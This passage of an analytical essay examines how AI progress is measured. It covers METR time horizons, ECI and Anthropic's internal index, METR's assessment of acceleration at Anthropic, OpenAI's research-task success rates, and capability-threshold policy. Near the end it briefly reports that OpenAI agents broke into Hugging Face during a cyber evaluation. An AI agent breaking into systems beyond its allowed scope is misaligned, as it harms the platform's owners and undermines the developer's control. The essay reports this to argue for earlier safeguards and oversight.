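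The slope becomes unreliable when the error in task times differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger people on the harder tasks. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short, and METR underestimates the newest models most. Suppose the best horizon seems to rise from 2 hours to 16 in a year, which is three doublings at four months each. If the times near 2 hours are right but those near 16 should be 32, the horizon actually doubled four times, once every three months. If the times for the longest tasks are instead too long, progress looks faster than it is.

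Changing the task set can also alter the slope, as it did in Time Horizon 1.1. ErnestScribbler's 10% therefore covers uncertainty about the human times, but not uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

Human time may also be an uneven scale for measuring difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

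This may explain part of the fast trend since 2024. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of about an hour. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every 80 days, over a range that includes most of the flat stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 113 days. Two pairs of models are too few to be sure, but a fit that starts in 2024 probably makes the underlying improvement look somewhat faster than it was.

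### Detecting a real acceleration

The ECI offers a separate test of whether progress has sped up, because it doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers data up to December 2025, fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores over time and found a break in April 2024. After the break, the top score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before. The single line that Ho and colleagues fitted rises by 13 points a year, which is between the two rates.

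Two lines with a movable break will always fit the data at least as well as one straight line, even if the growth rate never changed. The break is evidence of a real change only if it improves the fit by more than chance would. One way to check is to simulate many series with constant growth and realistic noise, find the best break in each, and count how often the fit improves at least as much as it does in the real data. Refitting without the newest models would show whether the break depends on them.

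The evidence for this break is fairly good. The break came long before the end of the data, so many models lie on each side of it. The newest ECI values are also more precise relative to the pace of progress. A typical error of 1.8 points equals about a month and a half of growth, whereas the error in Opus 4.6's time horizon equals nearly four months. *METR Time Horizons* notes that both measures began rising roughly twice as fast around early 2024. The uneven scale that Fithian found can't explain the change in the ECI. But the same AI models appear in both measures, and the ECI's spacing depends on Epoch AI's choice of curve.

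Ho and colleagues concluded that their method can detect rapid accelerations, such as one caused by AI systems automating AI research. How soon depends on the size of the speed-up, the scatter of the models and how often new ones arrive. As a rough guide, suppose a new leading model appears every seven weeks, and count a speed-up as visible when the models released since it began are, on average, two standard errors above the old line:

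| Measure | Change in pace | Scatter of each model, including measurement error | Visible after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 13 to 26 points a year | 2.5 points | 3 models, about 5 months |
| ECI | 13 to 19.5 points a year | 2.5 points | 5 models, about 8 months |
| Time horizon, precise measurements | Doubling every 4 months to every 2 | 0.58 doublings | 3 models, about 5 months |
| Time horizon, measurements as noisy as Opus 4.6's | Doubling every 4 months to every 2 | 1.06 doublings | 5 models, about 8 months |

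These times are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the old line is known exactly and that evaluators know when the break happened. Checking for a break after every release will also produce more false alarms than the two-standard-error rule implies. Even so, the last two rows show that noisy measurements could delay detection of the same speed-up by about three months.

In practice, detection can take even longer. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* dates the bend in Anthropic's scores to around October 2025, but METR didn't publish its estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, until November 2026.

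### Four ways to treat the newest cohort

A cohort is the set of models released in the same short period. Analysts can leave the newest cohort out of the fit, give it less weight, enter it as lower bounds, or refit the trend without each model in turn. The six-model example shows how much the choice matters. The true doubling time is four months, and the last model's measured horizon is twice its true value:

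| Treatment | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|
| Count all six models equally | 3.1 months |
| Leave out the last model | 4.0 months |
| Weight each model by its precision | 3.5 months |
| Enter the last model as "at least" its true value | 3.5 months |
| Enter the last model as "at least" half its true value | 3.9 months |
| Leave out each model in turn | 2.9 to 4.0 months |

Leaving out the newest models keeps their errors from affecting the slope and is easy to explain. But it discards the only evidence about whether the pace has just changed. If the last model really had jumped, the fit would still give four months. The slope also becomes less certain, with its standard error in this example rising by about a third without the last model and nearly doubling without the last two. This treatment makes sense for estimating the long-run trend but is a bad choice for a safety team watching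 for an acceleration.

Weighting by precision keeps every model in the fit. The 3.5-month estimate assumes measurement errors of 0.3 doublings for the first five models and 0.93 for the last, plus a scatter of 0.5 doublings in the models themselves. The last model then counts for about 30% as much as each of the others. Leaving out the scatter would reduce that to about 10%. The result is only as reliable as the published intervals, which don't account for problems such as a shared error in the longest task times. Estimates for the newest models are also nearly always the least certain, so a weighted line will tend to respond late when the pace changes.

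A lower bound suits a model such as Mythos Preview, whose horizon is too long for the test to measure, and it keeps the trend from falsely flattening. But a bound can only raise the end of the trend line. Even when the bound equals the model's true horizon, the fitted doubling time shortens to 3.5 months, because lines that pass above the bound fit better. A bound well below the line has almost no effect on the fit, so it provides little information about the speed of progress.

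Refitting the trend leaving out each model in turn shows how much the result depends on any one of them. In the example, removing any of the first five models gives a doubling time of 2.9 to 3.1 months, while removing the last one gives 4.0, so the apparent speed-up depends on a single release. This check can't distinguish a real jump from a bad measurement, and it can miss an error shared by several models. If the last two horizons are both twice their true values, removing either one still gives about 2.9 months. Removing both returns the doubling time to 4.0, so analysts should leave out whole cohorts as well as single models.

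For most purposes, the best main estimate is a weighted fit that treats off-scale models' results as lower bounds, published with the same fit excluding the newest cohort. If the two doubling times are close, the newest models haven't changed the trend much. If they are far apart, forecasters should treat the acceleration as possible and give the dates from both fits until another cohort or a different measure confirms it. Confirmation could take most of a year, so safety teams may need to act before then.

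## Estimating models that only their developer has tested

The newest points on a public trend chart belong to released models, but developers often have stronger ones they have not released. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic covers three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's chart of log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, includes an internal model that does better than GPT-6.2.

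Public data therefore describe older models than the ones developers are testing privately. If a company always waits four months before releasing a model, the public trend has the right slope but shows any change of pace four months late. The public trend is then 4.7 points behind if capability grows by 14 points a year, and 8.7 points behind if it grows by 26. A changing delay also distorts the slope. If the wait grows from two months to five over a year, that year's releases cover only nine months of progress, so the public trend rises 25% too slowly.

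Developers occasionally let outsiders use their internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable ones for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But that pilot exercise was about the risks from AI agents used inside the companies and did not aim to rank the models.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which it made by adapting Epoch AI's code and adding its own benchmarks. Since April 2026, when it published the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, it has used the index to assess whether its progress has sped up. According to a profile of Epoch AI that draws on the system card, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

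Few models link the public benchmarks to the internal ones, so an AECI score of 160 doesn't mean the same as an ECI score of 160. This matters less when Anthropic compares itself with its own past. It fits one line to its record-setting models up to a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the slopes:

slope ratio = points per year after the date / points per year before it

Adding ten points to every score or doubling every score leaves the ratio unchanged, but an error that affects only the top of the scale changes it. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest internal benchmarks, for example, the newest models get too many points and progress seems to speed up. Outsiders can't run those benchmarks to check.

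According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, the trend through Claude Opus 4.6, based on eight models, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic considered within the trend's normal error. Opus 4.7 didn't directly affect the slope ratio, because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. That is reasonable for a measure of the company's best model, but it means that one exceptional model can raise the ratio while an ordinary successor has no effect.

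The ratio also depends heavily on the date. Suppose Anthropic was exactly on the old line when the "after" period began, and we draw a straight line from there to Mythos Preview:

| Start of the "after" period | Gain by Mythos Preview | Points per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months earlier | 8.1 points | 48 | 3.6 |
| 6 months earlier | 12.6 points | 25 | 1.9 |
| 12 months earlier | 19.4 points | 19 | 1.4 |

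The same model could thus support a claim that progress had sped up by 40% or that its pace had more than tripled. Converting the jump into a time horizon adds more uncertainty. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* counted the jump as 2.86 doublings, which would put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 87 hours. At 5 points per doubling, a gain of 8.1 points would put it at about 37 hours. METR's tasks could show only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

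Anthropic did not treat the jump as evidence that AI was speeding up its research. It attributed the gains it could identify to human work but gave no details. Its later cards are hard to compare with one another because the index changed. The Opus 4.8 card, quoted in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, based that model's score on 11 evaluations, while earlier launches had used 25. If the evaluations' errors were independent, this would make the score about 50% less precise. The other models' values had also shifted slightly, and the post's author, who works on the ECI, infers that Anthropic had recalculated them on the smaller set.

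By autumn the cards did report an acceleration. According to thezvi, the estimated speed-up was at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 card, from September, and about 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. METR's assessment is therefore mainly an outside analysis of Anthropic's data, with little new testing of the models.

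METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | How many times as fast |
|---|---|
| AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

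If the earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, 1.9 times that is about 26 points a year. The range from 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgment, not a confidence interval, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Reasonable changes to the analysis can lower the estimate to 1.1, well below the interval's lower limit of 1.5, so the interval alone makes the result look more certain than it is.

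METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20% faster than measured, the ratio drops from 1.9 to 1.6. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while even if the frontier isn't speeding up.

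METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause of the acceleration. It guesses that AI use accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR's claim about compute, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments, but it makes the 80% estimate look quite uncertain.

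That 80% is a share of the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without that contribution the pace would have been 1.18. AI's added help therefore made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If the pace actually rose to 3, the same share means AI's added help made progress about 2.1 times as fast.

This helps to explain why Anthropic and METR seemed to disagree. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary, Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's "twice as fast" compares Anthropic with its own past, so both statements could be true. Still, METR concluded from the report's private version and other internal data that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted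 in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, with users of the best internal model reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to Infobae, METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster. For example, if staff did half of the work on a new model 12 times as fast, but the other half, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before, a 100-day project would take about 54 days. The company would then be only 1.8 times as fast.

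METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

### What the unreleased models add

Without the newest internal models, the slope ratio is about 1.7, the figure in the Haiku 5.5 card. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty. The internal models are more useful for helping to distinguish a faster pace from a single jump.

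Suppose Anthropic's pace stayed at 13.6 points a year, except that Mythos Preview added 5.8 points at once in April 2026, halfway between October 2025 and October 2026. A least-squares line through models spaced evenly over that year would rise by an extra 1.5 × 5.8, or 8.7 points a year. The slope ratio would then be (13.6 + 8.7) / 13.6, or about 1.6, close to the Haiku card's 1.7. One good model could therefore produce almost all of the apparent acceleration.

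The two explanations give different predictions for October. If there was a single jump, Anthropic's best model should still be about 6 points above the old line. If progress has run at 1.9 times the old pace all year, it should be about 12 points above. Over the next year, progress would be about 14 points after a single jump and about 26 at the faster pace. According to thezvi, the internal models' scores rule out the single jump.

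Analysts also have to date the models consistently. An unreleased model may have only the date its training ended, perhaps months before it would have been released. Mixing these dates with release dates places the newest models too early and makes the trend steeper. If a 26-point gain seems to take ten months instead of twelve, the pace looks 20% faster than it was.

### What readers must take on trust

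METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

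The claim that scores rose faster is the easiest to examine, because the public version includes the AECI results. But readers have to trust that Anthropic ran its internal benchmarks properly and chose them without favoring the newest models. Readers have much less evidence for the 80% share and the apparent lack of bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same files might have reached different conclusions.

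METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR's reliance on developers for future access is a harder problem, and it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could put that access at risk. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

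Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help others go faster, and so increase the risks. That is a good reason to withhold training methods, but a less convincing one for withholding summary measures and forecasts, especially since OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures despite a similar concern about competitors. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible.

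An earlier case shows why a developer's summary isn't enough. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that had a small sample and coarse answer options, and it counted one missing answer as a negative one. The conclusion was probably still right. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research.

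Access has since improved. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and tools similar to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Agreeing on these categories beforehand is better than letting the company decide what to redact after it has read the findings.

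### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI took a different approach in its November 2026 report, which compares how often its agents completed real research tasks without human help in March and in October. If we treat each range of task lengths as a single length, as before, METR's formula turns the success rates into rough time horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
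| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are especially unreliable because they come from drawing a curve through results at two task lengths and extending it to tasks about a tenth as long as the shorter length.

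*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved. The choice of tasks could matter a lot, because success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run models. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of a workload made up of just these two tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

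The bias can also go the other way, because people tend to give better agents harder work. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 79% to 90% on monitoring tasks and from 25% to 40% on coding tasks, but monitoring falls from 60% to 20% of the tasks, with coding making up the rest. Their overall success rate would drop from 57% to 50%.

OpenAI could remove part of this effect by calculating October's success rate with March's mix of tasks. That wouldn't be enough if the tasks within each category also changed. OpenAI could do better by saving a random sample of March's tasks, along with the code and data needed to attempt them, and running every later model on that sample. Even a few dozen tasks would help to distinguish improvements in the agents from improvements in how people delegate to them.

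TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates by category for August to October, which are more informative than the overall rate. Agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks. The communication figure would badly mislead a company that mostly needs infrastructure work.

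OpenAI also has an internal version of the ECI. On that index, the frontier has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's. That is 17% faster, a much smaller increase than the near doubling at Anthropic. If OpenAI's index has errors of about 1.8 points per model, like Epoch AI's, a slope between two models 15 months apart has an error of about 2 points a year. The 2.4-point difference is therefore weak evidence of acceleration. It is also unclear whether Anthropic is improving faster than OpenAI, because the companies' indices use different benchmarks and baselines.

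### Benchmark horizons and real work

Naam uses this kind of internal data to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Converting ECI scores into METR's time horizons gives roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as his estimates. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

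The best reply is that METR's task lengths reflect the time taken by a skilled programmer who is new to the problem, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this and notes that METR knew about it. If experts were ten times as fast, the gaps would shrink to a factor of between 3 and 4, which is still large.

The 80% level also magnifies the effect of failures unrelated to task length. In the two-point calculation from OpenAI's October figures, the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26 if 10% of the tasks were impossible, and to 44 if 20% were. Naam says that uncertainty about his adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions, and he is probably right that a gap would remain. But the multiple of 33 is much too uncertain to justify two digits of precision. At 50% success, OpenAI's 2.2 hours is about a seventh of METR's minimum of 16 hours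 for Mythos Preview, and the difference between experts and newcomers could explain that entire gap.

Naam's argument about growth is weaker than his argument about levels. It relies on a few months of data from a workplace where researchers were free to change what they delegated. If they gave better agents harder tasks of the same length, the measured horizon would grow more slowly than the agents' abilities. The slow growth he reports is therefore hard to interpret for the same reason as OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46%.

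Short horizons are also compatible with faster research. METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, so an agent that can't finish a four-hour task alone may still save a researcher three of those hours. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked about staff instead, the median was 40%. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that the agents are useful on jobs longer than 16 minutes, even if they are reliable only on jobs that short.

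Naam's data are strong evidence against treating a 16-hour benchmark horizon as two days of unsupervised work. They are much weaker evidence against METR's finding at Anthropic, which is about how fast benchmark scores improve, not how well those scores predict performance on messier work.

### Treating a danger threshold as reached

Developers have to decide on safeguards before these disputes are settled. Most set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards for models that cross them. When the tests are too easy to give an upper limit on a model's capabilities, a developer may be able to show that the model is at least fairly dangerous, but not that it is below the threshold. One policy is to treat the model as having crossed the threshold until someone can show that it hasn't.

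Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, the 2025 version reserves this level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and that it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called it the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI began the rollout two days later and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

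Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the threshold as reached has the lower expected cost when:

p > F / (F + M)

The cutoff is just under 5% if a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 33% if it is twice as harmful. Nobody knows precisely how much harm each error would do, but a successful attack on a hospital or power network could do irreversible damage, while a developer can lift a restriction once it has better evidence.

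A false alarm still does harm. The delay was modest, since the rollout came less than four weeks after OpenAI's warning. The lasting harm is to security workers, who want to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The released version of Astra refuses to write working exploits, which hinders these workers as well as criminals.

Missing a capability can do harm even before release. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, so restrictions that began only on launch day would have come too late. This is a good reason to apply the policy to internal use, as OpenAI did in August.

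The "cannot rule out" rule has a weakness, though, because no finite set of tests can reduce the probability to zero. Once a test is saturated, it can't rule out any later model either, and the Critical label will no longer distinguish between them. Developers should state how low the probability has to be and which results would lower it. For cyber skills, OpenAI's version of ExploitBench that uses recent software flaws is more useful for this than the original, which Astra has saturated.

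Anthropic handled a similar uncertainty differently. In its August Risk Report, it judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but with less confidence than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under OpenAI's approach to Astra, that plausibility would have been enough to treat the threshold as reached.

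The low risk makes Anthropic's possible error less serious, but an early warning threshold is supposed to trigger before the risk becomes high. It should require less evidence than a threshold that stops a release, and the first steps it triggers should be small and easy to reverse, such as an outside review or closer monitoring of internal agents. A developer could then act on a 10% probability without having to argue that the danger is already there.
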